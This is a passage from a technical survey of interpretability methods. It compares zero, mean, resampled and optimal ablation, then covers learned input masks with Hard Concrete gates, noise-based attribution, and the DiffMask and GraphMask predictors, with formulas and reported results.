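Retraining makes little sense for a study of one network's internal components, so that work has to choose a replacement value for the network as it is. Zero is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a component. To see what difference this makes, split a component's value into its average and the rest, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads:

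$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both the mean $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, the part that varies with the input, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose a neuron's value is between 4.9 and 5.1 on every input, and later layers have adapted to a value near 5. Zeroing the neuron could do a lot of damage, even though its value carries almost no information about the input.

Zero and mean ablation should agree when the mean activation $\mu$ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested this by ablating the 1% of units most involved in grammatical agreement. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, average activations were tiny, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was lower in Gemma (0.766) and GPT-2 (0.541), where average activations are often far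 from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the two methods had similar effects in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads most important for school maths problems lowered performance on them by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

The clearest case of zero ablation misleading researchers comes from image models. Some vision transformers have register tokens, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) replaced the registers' hidden states after every layer in four ways. In a small version of DINOv3, zeros cut image classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Averages, random noise with matching mean and variance, and registers taken from other images all left it between 62.0% and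 62.1%. When the task was labelling the regions of an image, zeros cut accuracy from 78.5% to 47.6%, and the other three replacements left it at 78.6%.

The model depends on plausible values in the registers, but these tasks don't require the values computed for each image. Replacing the CLS token's hidden states with their average cut classification accuracy to 0.1%, as zeroing them did, so mean ablation can detect reliance on content that varies from image to image. The tasks used the model's features without further training, and Parodi and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuned models would depend more on the registers' content.

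The choice of replacement matters more when a test keeps a few components and replaces the rest. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, identified the components behind individual predictions of a language model with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2.

| | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes when only these components are replaced | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Prediction survives when everything else is replaced | 33% | 5% | 3% |

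Oskin's explanation is that most of what this model's components write at a position makes the predicted token less likely. Zeroing everything outside the chosen set also removes those contributions, which can make the prediction more likely than in the intact model. Learned masks are usually trained to replace as much as possible, so they resemble the second row.

A resampled value is realistic on its own, but it can conflict with the rest of the computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia language models for circuits (subsets of components and connections claimed to carry out one behaviour) on a copying task, separately for rare and common tokens. Under resampling, connections found for only one frequency band helped slightly more on that band than on others, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. The gap was at most 0.012 under zero ablation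 and not statistically significant under mean ablation, so they attribute it to resampling.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance, leaving little room for a gap to appear. Under mean ablation, the gap in the three largest models was 0.048 to 0.069, which was not significant but was larger than under resampling.

Mean ablation can also do damage that has little to do with lost content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studies an image classifier that combines attention with another type of layer. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ adds a vector $\bar{x} - x$ to the network's running total. As a control, Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of that vector, which keeps its size but destroys its relation to what the block computed.

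In the smallest model, the real and shuffled versions did almost the same damage. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points, although removing a block did only 0.34 points of damage on average. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, so the control can detect when content matters.

### Optimal ablation

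Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never arose in training.

In one example task, GPT-2 should complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". If a component carries the name "John" and resampling replaces it with "Tom" from another prompt, the model may predict "Tom", which is a worse failure than if it merely lacked the name. A replacement may also activate a pathway that the model normally does not use.

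To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(X; A \leftarrow a),\, f(X)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model's full output, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered output is from the original. The average is over the inputs of one task.

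Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the removed part is replaced with the constant $a$, and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimizes it. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have an expected loss below $g(a^*)$. Zero and mean ablation give $g(0)$ and $g(\mu)$, and resampling draws $a$ at random, so its expected loss is an average of values of $g$. None of these can be below the minimum. This bound doesn't apply to counterfactual replacement, because its value depends on the input and so may reveal something about it.

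There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside models, trains each constant for up to 1,000 steps and ends training early if the loss on held-out examples stops improving.

On the name task, the median attention head or feed-forward block had an optimal-ablation loss equal to 11.1% of its zero-ablation loss, 33.0% of its mean-ablation loss and 17.7% of its resampling loss. Optimal ablation gives the lowest loss by definition, but the size of the difference suggests that spoofing causes most of the damage under the other methods. Counterfactual replacement, a careful test designed for this task that swaps only the names, provides some independent evidence. Its ranking of components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.825 with the ranking from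 mean ablation and 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

One objection is that an optimised value can carry information about the task, though not about the particular input, since it is the same for every input. Suppose a component signals "the answer is a name" on every prompt in the dataset. The best constant will signal the same thing, so the component will seem unimportant even if the model would fail without that signal. Mean ablation would also miss this dependence, while zero ablation would reveal it. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value might convey at least weak information to the model.

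A large loss under optimal ablation is strong evidence that the model uses the component, because even the most favourable constant couldn't make up for its removal. A small loss is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into components and requires that removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant ones, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Testing every combination is infeasible, so the method draws some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for those that change the output most. This catches cases in which two components can be removed together but not separately, which a test that always removes both would miss.

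For a set of components, the best constants depend on which other components are replaced, so computing them in advance isn't enough. Li and Janson instead learn the constants and the mask together. They give each connection between components a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and pass on

$$\alpha A(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, a,$$

so that $\alpha = 1$ keeps the original value and $\alpha = 0$ replaces it completely. On the name task, with 1,000 connections kept, the loss was 32% lower than for the best circuit under counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

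## Learning a mask by gradient descent

The searches described so far test candidate masks one at a time. Gradient descent instead adjusts every entry of one mask a little at each step. This requires replacing the yes-or-no choice of whether to erase each feature with a quantity that changes smoothly.

### A trainable objective

Each token gets a gate $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and the network receives

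$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\,x_i + (1 - z_i)\,b$$

in place of the token's starting vector $x_i$. As with Li and Janson's gates, the method learns the replacement vector $b$ along with the mask.

Let $y = f(x)$ now stand for the whole output, such as the probabilities of all the classes, and let $\hat{y} = f(\hat{x})$. De Cao and colleagues look for the mask with the fewest non-zero gates that keeps the output close to the original:

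$$\min_{z,\,b}\ \|z\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad D(y\,\|\,\hat{y}) \le m, \qquad \|z\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0].$$

The count $\|z\|_0$ is the L0 penalty. $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c y_c \log(y_c/\hat{y}_c)$, which is 0 when the two outputs match. The optimization problem is the same as in subset erasure, except that it uses a divergence instead of a check on the label.

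The margin $m$ sets how far the prediction from the masked input may diverge from the original. De Cao and colleagues used 0.5 for a sentiment model and 1 for question answering. If the original model is certain of one class, a divergence of 0.5 means the masked input gives that class a probability of 0.61, and a divergence of 1 means a probability of 0.37.

The constraint doesn't quite guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. With two classes, the output could change from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7) at a divergence of only 0.34. The constraint does limit gains in confidence. Raising the predicted class from 0.7 to 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.78, so with a margin of 0.5 a mask can't make that change by removing the evidence against the class.

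Gradient descent can't handle such a constraint directly, so De Cao and colleagues use Lagrangian relaxation, which turns it into a penalty with an adjustable price $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{z,\,b}\ \|z\|_0 + \lambda\big(D(y\,\|\,\hat{y}) - m\big).$$

Training lowers this expression with respect to the mask and $b$, and raises it with respect to $\lambda$. When the output has changed too much, $D - m$ is positive, so $\lambda$ grows and removals are penalized more heavily. When $D - m$ is negative, $\lambda$ shrinks and more tokens are removed. For example, if $\lambda$ is 10 and removing "cast" raises the divergence by 0.02, the removal lowers the count by 1 and adds only 0.2 to the penalty, so "cast" is removed. If removing "great" raises the divergence by 0.6, it adds 6 to the penalty, so "great" stays.

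With a fixed penalty weight, someone would have to guess which weight gives the desired result. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) use the same relaxation but swap the constraint and the objective, fixing the share of the text to keep and minimising the classification error. Their classifier learns from the selected words alone, so the mask is part of the model, whereas De Cao and colleagues explain an existing model without changing it.

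When the objective covers many examples, it is a sum over the dataset with a single multiplier $\lambda$. This multiplier can enforce the margin only on the total divergence, so the divergence on some examples may exceed the margin.

### Why a step function gives no gradient

A step function can turn each token's score into a gate, 1 for positive scores and 0 for the rest, but gradient descent can't learn the scores because their gradients are zero. For example, raising a score from 2.3 to 2.4 leaves the gate at 1, so the masked input and the output stay the same. The derivative is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. The same is true of the L0 count, which stays constant between jumps, such as from 7 to 6.

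Random gates avoid this problem. If gate $i$ is non-zero with probability $p_i$, the expected count is $\sum_i p_i$. Both this count and the expected divergence change smoothly with the probabilities. The gradient of the expected divergence is still difficult to estimate, because the network runs only on particular random draws of the gates.

### The Hard Concrete gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, solved this for pruning, which deletes weights from a network while it trains. Their Hard Concrete distribution has one trainable number per gate, the location $\gamma$. It also has a temperature $\tau$ and two stretch limits, $l < 0$ and $r \ge 1$, which stay fixed. Drawing a gate takes three steps:

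1. **Sample.** Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute $s = \text{sigmoid}\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma)/\tau\big)$.
2. **Stretch.** Compute $\bar{s} = s(r - l) + l$, which lies between $l$ and $r$.
3. **Clip.** Set $z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$.

All the randomness comes from $u$, which doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so once $u$ is drawn, $z$ is a deterministic function of $\gamma$ that backpropagation can differentiate. A low temperature pushes $s$ towards 0 or 1. Stretching moves part of the range below 0, and clipping turns that part into exact zeros.

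De Cao and colleagues set $\tau = 0.2$, $l = -0.2$ and $r = 1.0$. With these settings and a location of 0, three draws look like this:

| $u$ | $s$ after sampling | $\bar{s}$ after stretching | Gate $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.014 | −0.183 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The chance of a non-zero gate has a simple formula. The gate is non-zero when $\bar{s} > 0$, which means $s > -l/(r-l)$. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides gives

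$$\log u - \log(1-u) > \tau \log\frac{-l}{r} - \gamma.$$

The left side exceeds any number $t$ with probability $\text{sigmoid}(-t)$, so

$$P(z \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\gamma - \tau\log\frac{-l}{r}\Big) = \text{sigmoid}(\gamma + 0.32),$$

because $-0.2 \times \log 0.2 = 0.32$. The chance is about 0.58 at a location of 0, 0.995 at 5 and 0.06 at −3. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected L0 count exactly, so that part of the objective needs no sampling.

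De Cao and colleagues' paper gives the stretch as $s(l - r) + r$, which is backwards. With that formula, a location of 5 would keep a token only 0.9% of the time, although the paper describes 5 as a starting value that makes keeping likely. The direction given above matches Louizos and colleagues' paper and *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

After clipping, a gate's location still receives a gradient through the network, though not from draws that end at exactly 0. A gate at location −3 still opens in 6% of draws, and on those the gradient can indicate that keeping the token would reduce the divergence. Louizos and colleagues point out that averaging over the noise turns the clipped function into a smooth sigmoid, not a flat step function. The corners at 0 and 1 cause no problem because, as Bastings and colleagues note, a draw lands exactly on a corner with probability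 zero.

De Cao and colleagues start the locations near 5 and call this fundamental for good convergence. At a location of 5, about 89% of draws leave a 25-word sentence with no word fully replaced. At a location of 0, only about one draw in a million would do so, and training would start from inputs with 42% of their words fully replaced on average.

Random gates also expose effects that only appear when several tokens go at once. Take the classifier for which either "great" or "superb" is enough. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances of keeping the two words, and let $d$ be the divergence when both are gone. Ignoring partly open gates, the expected objective for the pair is

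$$p_1 + p_2 + \lambda d\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

While both words are almost always present, lowering either probability reduces the expected number of words kept and barely changes the prediction, so both probabilities fall. Eventually both words are missing at the same time often enough to affect the prediction. If $p_2$ is then slightly higher than $p_1$, the gradient pushes $p_2$ up and $p_1$ down until the mask keeps only "superb", which is sufficient on its own.

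### Why only an exact zero removes a token

With a gate of 0.01, the network receives $b + 0.01(x_i - b)$, so two different words still produce two different vectors. Their difference is a hundredth of its original size but points in the same direction, and later layers may be able to amplify it. If $b$ is a vector of zeros and the next operation rescales its input to a standard size, as layer normalisation does in transformers, the gate has almost no effect. With a gate of 0, the network receives $b$ whatever the word was.

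De Cao and colleagues' attribution score is the probability that a gate is non-zero, not the gate's average value. Their method only needs to distinguish zero from non-zero, so they set the upper stretch limit to 1.0, which means a gate never reaches exactly 1.

Partly open gates are still a complication because the final mask has only zeros and ones, while training also uses values in between. At location 0 with the settings above, about 42% of draws are exactly 0 and 35% are above 0.95, which leaves 23% in the middle. An optimiser could settle on a mixture of a token and $b$ that works well but has no counterpart in the final mask. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds another constraint that limits the expected number of gates strictly between 0 and 1, and rounds each gate to 0 or 1 after training.

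### Other ways to train a gate

REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, keeps the gates strictly 0 or 1 and never differentiates through them. It draws a mask $z$, computes the loss $L(z)$, and makes the choices in that mask more or less likely depending on the result. If gate $i$ is 1 with probability $p_i = \text{sigmoid}(\gamma_i)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\mathbb{E}[L(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(L(z) - c)(z_i - p_i)\big],$$

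where $c$ is a reference value, such as a running average of recent losses, that reduces the noise. The estimate is correct on average, but every gate in a draw receives the same number $L(z) - c$. If a draw happens to drop "the" and keep "great", both choices get equal credit for the good result, and only many more draws can separate them. Backpropagation through a Hard Concrete gate gives each token its own derivative.

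Bastings and colleagues compared clipped gates with REINFORCE on 220,000 beer reviews, tuning both methods to select similar amounts of text. Their gates were stretched and clipped like Hard Concrete gates but used a different starting distribution. Human annotators had marked the sentences relevant to each aspect of the beer. For look, 98.1% of the words selected with the clipped gates fell in marked sentences, against 94.8% with REINFORCE. The corresponding figures were 96.8% and 95.1% for smell, and 89.8% and 80.5% for palate. Agreement with human annotations is weak evidence about what an existing model does, but this classifier received only the selected words.

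The 2021 paper by De Cao and colleagues compares Hard Concrete gates with REINFORCE more directly. They searched a recurrent language model with 1,300 hidden units for a few units whose replacement would flip its choice between two words, such as a singular and a plural verb. At the same sparsity setting, Hard Concrete gates succeeded on 92.3% of examples with 4.3 units on average and took half an hour to train, while REINFORCE succeeded on 87.6% with 6.0 units and took 3.6 hours. With a looser setting, REINFORCE succeeded on 100% of examples, but it used 20 units and took 5.2 hours.

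Straight-through estimation applies the step function in the forward pass, then computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function. This takes little computation, but Louizos and colleagues object that the gradients are biased. For a closed gate, backpropagation computes the effect of opening it slightly, but the gate can only jump from 0 to 1. In a nonlinear network, the slight opening and the full jump may have effects with opposite signs.

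Another option is an ordinary sigmoid gate, $z_i = \text{sigmoid}(\theta_i/T)$, with an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the gates. Annealing lowers the temperature $T$ during training, so that the gates move towards 0 and 1. The gradients are easy to compute, but a sigmoid never gives exactly 0, so every "removed" token can leak until the final rounding. (Methods that learn one mask for a whole task often use sigmoids anyway and keep the $k$ largest gates.)

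The L1 penalty also rewards shrinking gates without closing them. Moving a gate from 1 to 0.5 halves its penalty, even though the token is still there, and a hundred gates at 0.01 are penalized as much as one fully open gate. An L0 penalty counts each of those hundred gates as 1. Louizos and colleagues make the same point about network weights, noting that L1 produces sparsity by shrinking values, while L0 penalizes all nonzero values equally.

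### Adding noise instead of removing

Two related methods avoid 0-or-1 gates altogether by adding random noise to a part and measuring how much noise the network tolerates.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, add Gaussian noise to every word vector, with a separate standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each word. They then look for the largest amounts of noise that leave a chosen hidden state $h$ nearly unchanged. Apart from a scaling constant, which $w$ absorbs here, they minimise

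$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma_i + \frac{1}{w}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\Phi(x + \varepsilon) - h\big\|^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the part of the network that computes $h$, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $w$ sets the trade-off. The first term rewards noise. It comes from the entropy of a Gaussian, so a large $\sigma_i$ means that many different vectors in place of word $i$ would lead to about the same hidden state, and therefore that the state has discarded most of the information about the word. In "It is very funny!", the word "It" can take a lot of noise and "funny" only a little.

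They applied this layer by layer to a film-review sentence that praises a "rare bird". BERT discarded information about "to" and "it" first and about "enough" near the end, but kept information about "charm" and "memorable". The method can also help choose training settings. In a small transformer trained with a strong penalty on large weights, the last layer kept information about only "rare". With a weaker penalty, it also kept information about "charm".

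This method's scores describe what a hidden state contains, and some of that information may have no effect on the output. Guan and colleagues distinguish their measure from a word's contribution to the prediction. The formula also treats the words as independent, given the hidden state. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) adds that the noise measure gives the size of a word's contribution but not which class the word favours.

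Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed a noise method for image classifiers that is closer to a mask. At one layer, they replace each value $v$ with

$$z\,v + (1 - z)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that value over many images. A gate of 0 therefore gives pure noise of a realistic size. The loss is the classification error plus a constant times an upper bound on the information that gets through. For a single value, the bound is

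$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1-z)^2 + z^2\,\frac{(v-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\Big] - \log(1-z),$$

which becomes bits after division by $\log 2$. For a value one standard deviation from its mean, a gate of 0.99 lets through about 7 bits, a gate of 0.5 about 0.6 bits and a gate of 0.01 about 0.0002 bits. Fresh noise drowns out the small remaining signal, so a small gate blocks almost everything even without being exactly 0. The cost is also smooth, and ordinary sigmoid gates are enough.

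Fitting a mask to one image takes ten optimisation steps with ten noisy copies each, or 100 runs of the network. Schulz and colleagues compared the method with other attribution methods on images in which the main object filled less than a third of the frame. With ResNet-50, up to 62% of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the hand-drawn box around the object, compared with 47% for the best competing method.

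Because the information cost is an upper bound, a region that scores zero bits is provably unnecessary for the prediction. But Schulz and colleagues note that the network might still use information from that region when there is no noise. They add that if a picture shows several objects of the same class, the method may discard some of them. The method's loss rewards a high probability for the target class but does not require it to match the original value. After fitting, this probability was usually close to 1, which they interpret as a sign that the mask had removed only evidence against the class.

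### Comparison with exact search

Exact search is feasible on short inputs, where it can show whether gradient descent solves the erasure problem. De Cao and colleagues ran this test using their exact solutions for a classifier with a single recurrent layer (a GRU) on film-review sentences of up to 25 words. They fitted a separate mask to each sentence, once with Hard Concrete gates and once with REINFORCE, using a moving average as the reference value.

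| | Hard Concrete gates | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against the exact solution | 81.26 | 74.69 |
| Recall against the exact solution | 85.89 | 80.82 |
| F1 | 80.75 | 73.57 |
| Sentences where the method found the optimum | 32.67 | 8.83 |
| Tokens kept | 30.58 | 33.13 |

Precision is the share of the mask's kept tokens that exact search also keeps, and recall is the share of exact search's kept tokens that the mask also keeps. F1 combines them, and it is lower than both here because it is averaged over sentences. The two methods kept similar amounts of text, but Hard Concrete gates found an optimal solution almost four times as often.

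They still missed it for two thirds of the sentences, in a small network with short inputs. No such comparison exists for BERT on long passages, where exact search is usually impossible, so the quality of the approximation there is unknown. The small-network comparison does show that much of REINFORCE's shortfall came from the optimiser, since both methods optimised the same objective.

### Solving the same problem better

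A mask learned for a single input is an approximate solution to subset erasure, so it has the same hindsight bias. A better optimiser can't remove this bias, because the exact solution has it too. On the question about where the Broncos practised, De Cao and colleagues' method gave much the same result as exact search when fitted to that example alone. The two noise methods, also fitted to single examples, assigned most of the importance to the answer and to the words that indicate the question type.

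The digit-counting network's structure shows what the right attribution is, so each method's scores can be checked numerically. The first layer marks the digits that the question asks about and the recurrent layer counts them, so the credit should be split equally among the hidden states of the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues measured how far each method's scores were from this split using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 0.69. The divergence was 0.27 for exact erasure, 0.24 for Guan and colleagues' method and 0.18 for Schulz and colleagues' method.

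Learning the replacement vector $b$ makes the problem worse when the mask is fitted to a single example. When De Cao and colleagues did this for a BERT sentiment model, the optimiser masked every hidden state in every layer. Since $b$ had only one prediction to reproduce, training could turn it into a substitute for the whole sentence. Such a mask satisfies the constraint and gets the best possible score, because it keeps no hidden states, but it gives no information about which words the model used.

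## Predicting the mask from hidden states

A mask fitted to one prediction can exploit any shortcut that works for that prediction. In DiffMask, De Cao and colleagues instead train a small network, the mask predictor, on thousands of inputs to compute masks from hidden states. Researchers can then apply it to inputs outside its training set.

### From hidden states to a mask

To compute a mask for an input at depth $\ell$, DiffMask takes five steps:

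1. Run the model on the full input, and store the output $y$ and the hidden states $h^{(0)}, \dots, h^{(\ell)}$, where $h^{(0)}$ holds the tokens' starting vectors.
2. For every token $i$ and every layer $k$ up to $\ell$, feed the token's starting vector $x_i$ and its hidden state $h_i^{(k)}$ to a small classifier that belongs to layer $k$.
3. Use the classifier's output as the location of a Hard Concrete gate, and draw a vote $v_i^{(k)}$ from it. A vote of 0 drops the token.
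4. Multiply the token's votes to get its gate, $z_i^{(\ell)} = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$.
5. Replace the input tokens according to these gates, using a learned vector $b$, and run the model again from the first layer to get $\hat{y}$.

Training uses the objective from the previous section, summed over a dataset. It adjusts the classifiers and $b$ and keeps the model's weights fixed. After training, a single run of the model gives the scores for all depths.

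Each classifier has one hidden layer, a quarter as wide as the model's hidden states. It computes

$$\gamma_i^{(k)} = 10\,\tanh\!\big(\mathrm{NN}^{(k)}([x_i;\,h_i^{(k)}])\big) + c^{(k)},$$

where $\gamma_i^{(k)}$ is the gate's location and $c^{(k)}$ is a learned constant. For the base BERT model this comes to about 295,000 weights per layer. A classifier receives one token's vectors at a time and never the whole sentence, although in BERT the hidden state already contains information about the other words.

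Training the predictor takes much more computation than explaining one input. For the sentiment model, De Cao and colleagues trained it on 8,544 sentences for 100 epochs, which required at least 850,000 masked runs. The predictor therefore saves computation only when explaining many inputs.

### Why the shortcut stops working

Sharing the classifiers across a dataset prevents most shortcuts. Exact erasure had reduced the sequence 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1 to a single 8. A classifier that receives only one digit's vectors cannot distinguish one 8 from the other two, and if it dropped all the 8s, the predictions for many other sequences would change.

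Sharing also constrains the replacement vector. A vector fitted to a single sentence could stand in for that sentence, but one vector can't do this for thousands of sentences with different labels. Without sharing or a learned vector, the method had trouble finding any meaningful pattern.

The other safeguard is that the predictor gets no information from layers above $\ell$. Schulz and colleagues also proposed a version of their noise method that trains a second network to predict masks, but that network receives later layers too. De Cao and colleagues expect it to suffer from hindsight bias because it can base the mask on the prediction.

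This second safeguard must weaken towards the top of the network, because the last hidden states contain the prediction. In question answering, BERT's output layer computes the start and end of the answer directly from them. A predictor that receives the same states could learn to keep the answer and drop most of the rest, much as exact erasure does. Masks from lower layers are therefore better evidence against hindsight bias than masks from the last few layers.

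### Votes can only remove tokens

The votes are separate random draws, so the probability that token $i$ survives to depth $\ell$ is

$$P\big(z_i^{(\ell)} \neq 0\big) = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} P\big(v_i^{(k)} \neq 0\big).$$

Each extra layer multiplies a token's mask value by a number no greater than 1. A plot of how many input tokens remain at each depth can therefore only fall or stay level, whatever the model does. If a token looked irrelevant at layer 3 but relevant at layer 9, the curve could not rise to show it.

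A curve can fall steadily even if the hidden states are not changing. If all 13 classifiers for a base BERT model gave a token a 90% chance of staying, the product would be 0.90 at the embedding layer and 0.25 at the top. The layer where a curve drops sharply is more informative, as is how that layer differs between tokens.

A second version of DiffMask masks hidden states instead of input tokens. A classifier at layer $\ell$ uses only $h_i^{(\ell)}$ to decide whether to replace it with a vector learned for that layer, and the model then recomputes the layers above. De Cao and colleagues wanted to find out whether a state's usefulness can be predicted from the state alone, so this version doesn't multiply votes across layers. Its gate values can therefore rise as well as fall from layer to layer.

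### Counting digits

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct attribution, but De Cao and colleagues could work it out for their digit-counting network. Its input is a sequence of up to 10 digits and a query of two digits, $n$ and $m$, such as 8 and 1. On average, half the digits in the sequence are $n$ or $m$. There are more than $10^{10}$ possible sequences and only 10,000 examples, so memorising the examples would not solve the task.

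The network's feed-forward layer combines each digit with the query and compresses the result into a hidden state of two numbers. A recurrent layer then reads these states in order, and a linear classifier predicts the answer from the recurrent layer's final state. The feed-forward layer processes each digit separately, so it can't count.

Each state had only two numbers, so De Cao and colleagues could plot them all. Straight lines could separate the states into three clusters, one each for digits equal to $n$, digits equal to $m$ and all other digits. These clusters are the evidence that the first part marks the relevant digits and the second counts them. The correct attribution therefore gives equal credit to the states of every $n$ and $m$.

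Measured by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from equal credit, integrated gradients did no better than exact erasure, while DiffMask matched the correct attribution.

| Method | Divergence from the correct attribution |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Schulz and colleagues | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

Giving all the credit to one digit has a divergence of 0.22 when two digits should share it and 0.32 when three should. The score for exact erasure is therefore about what one would expect from a method that always keeps a single digit of a short sequence.

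The predictor can mask the input digits more selectively when it uses deeper hidden states. At the embedding layer, DiffMask gave every digit in the sequence the same score. A digit's embedding doesn't depend on the query, so the predictor has to keep every digit in case it is one of the two that count. With the states after the feed-forward layer, it kept the 8s and 1s with equal scores and dropped the rest. De Cao and colleagues report the same pattern across the whole test set.

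This test uses a different standard from erasure's own, which exact erasure met perfectly. The task also suits DiffMask well, because a simple classifier can tell whether a digit matters from the state at that digit's own position, and the masks use only states from before the counting starts. A predictor that also received the recurrent layer's states would have access to running totals and might learn to drop some of the 8s.

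### The same gates with and without a shared predictor

The digit experiment compares DiffMask with methods that differ from it in several ways, so it can't isolate the effect of sharing the predictor. A related experiment in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) does measure this effect. The paper introduces GraphMask, a method for networks that represent text as a graph and pass messages along its edges. For each edge in each layer, a small classifier takes the states of the two nodes and the message between them, and determines whether to replace the message with a learned vector.

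Schlichtkrull and colleagues also used a counting task as their test. A central node has 6 to 12 edges of different colours, and a one-layer network has to decide whether there are more edges of colour $x$ than of colour $y$. The trained network made no mistakes, so the correct explanation keeps all the edges of both colours and no others. They tested two versions of their method, one with the shared classifier and one with gates fitted to each example separately. They also tested GNNExplainer, an earlier method that fits partly open gates to each example.

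| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted per example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Schulz and colleagues' method, adapted | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared classifier | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The gates and the objective are the same in both GraphMask rows, so the gap between 41.2 and 99.4 comes from sharing. Methods that search each example have low recall because one edge of colour $x$ is enough to reproduce a "yes", and no messages are needed to reproduce a "no". Integrated gradients does far better here than on the digits, probably because this test only checks whether a score passes a threshold (chosen to give the best F1 on validation data), while the divergence used for the digits also penalises unequal scores.

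Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a similar contrast in a network with three graph layers that answers questions by combining several documents. With the shared classifier, 51.6% of the edges kept were in the bottom layer. When the masks were fitted separately to each example, 0.4% were in the bottom layer and 91.0% in the top one. Removing the bottom layer cut accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, which suggests that the per-example masks were wrong about which layers matter most. This check doesn't require knowing the correct attribution in advance, so it is probably the best evidence that sharing the classifier helps on a real task.

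### Does the network "know" a token is irrelevant?

De Cao and colleagues interpret the masks as showing what a network "knows" at each depth. On the question about where the Broncos practised, for instance, DiffMask dropped "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 of BERT's 24 layers. They say the model needs that many layers to "realize" that the hotel is irrelevant.

This approach combines two kinds of evidence. The second run of the model is an intervention, and it shows that the output barely changes when the dropped tokens are missing. The claim about depth comes from the classifier, which works like a probing classifier, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from hidden states. If a probing classifier succeeds, the states contain information about the property, but later layers may not use it.

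Researchers have raised this objection to probing for years. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the worry that a complex probe may infer features that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream accesses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews work in which probes recovered the correct answer from the hidden states of models that had given a wrong one, so that information didn't determine the output.

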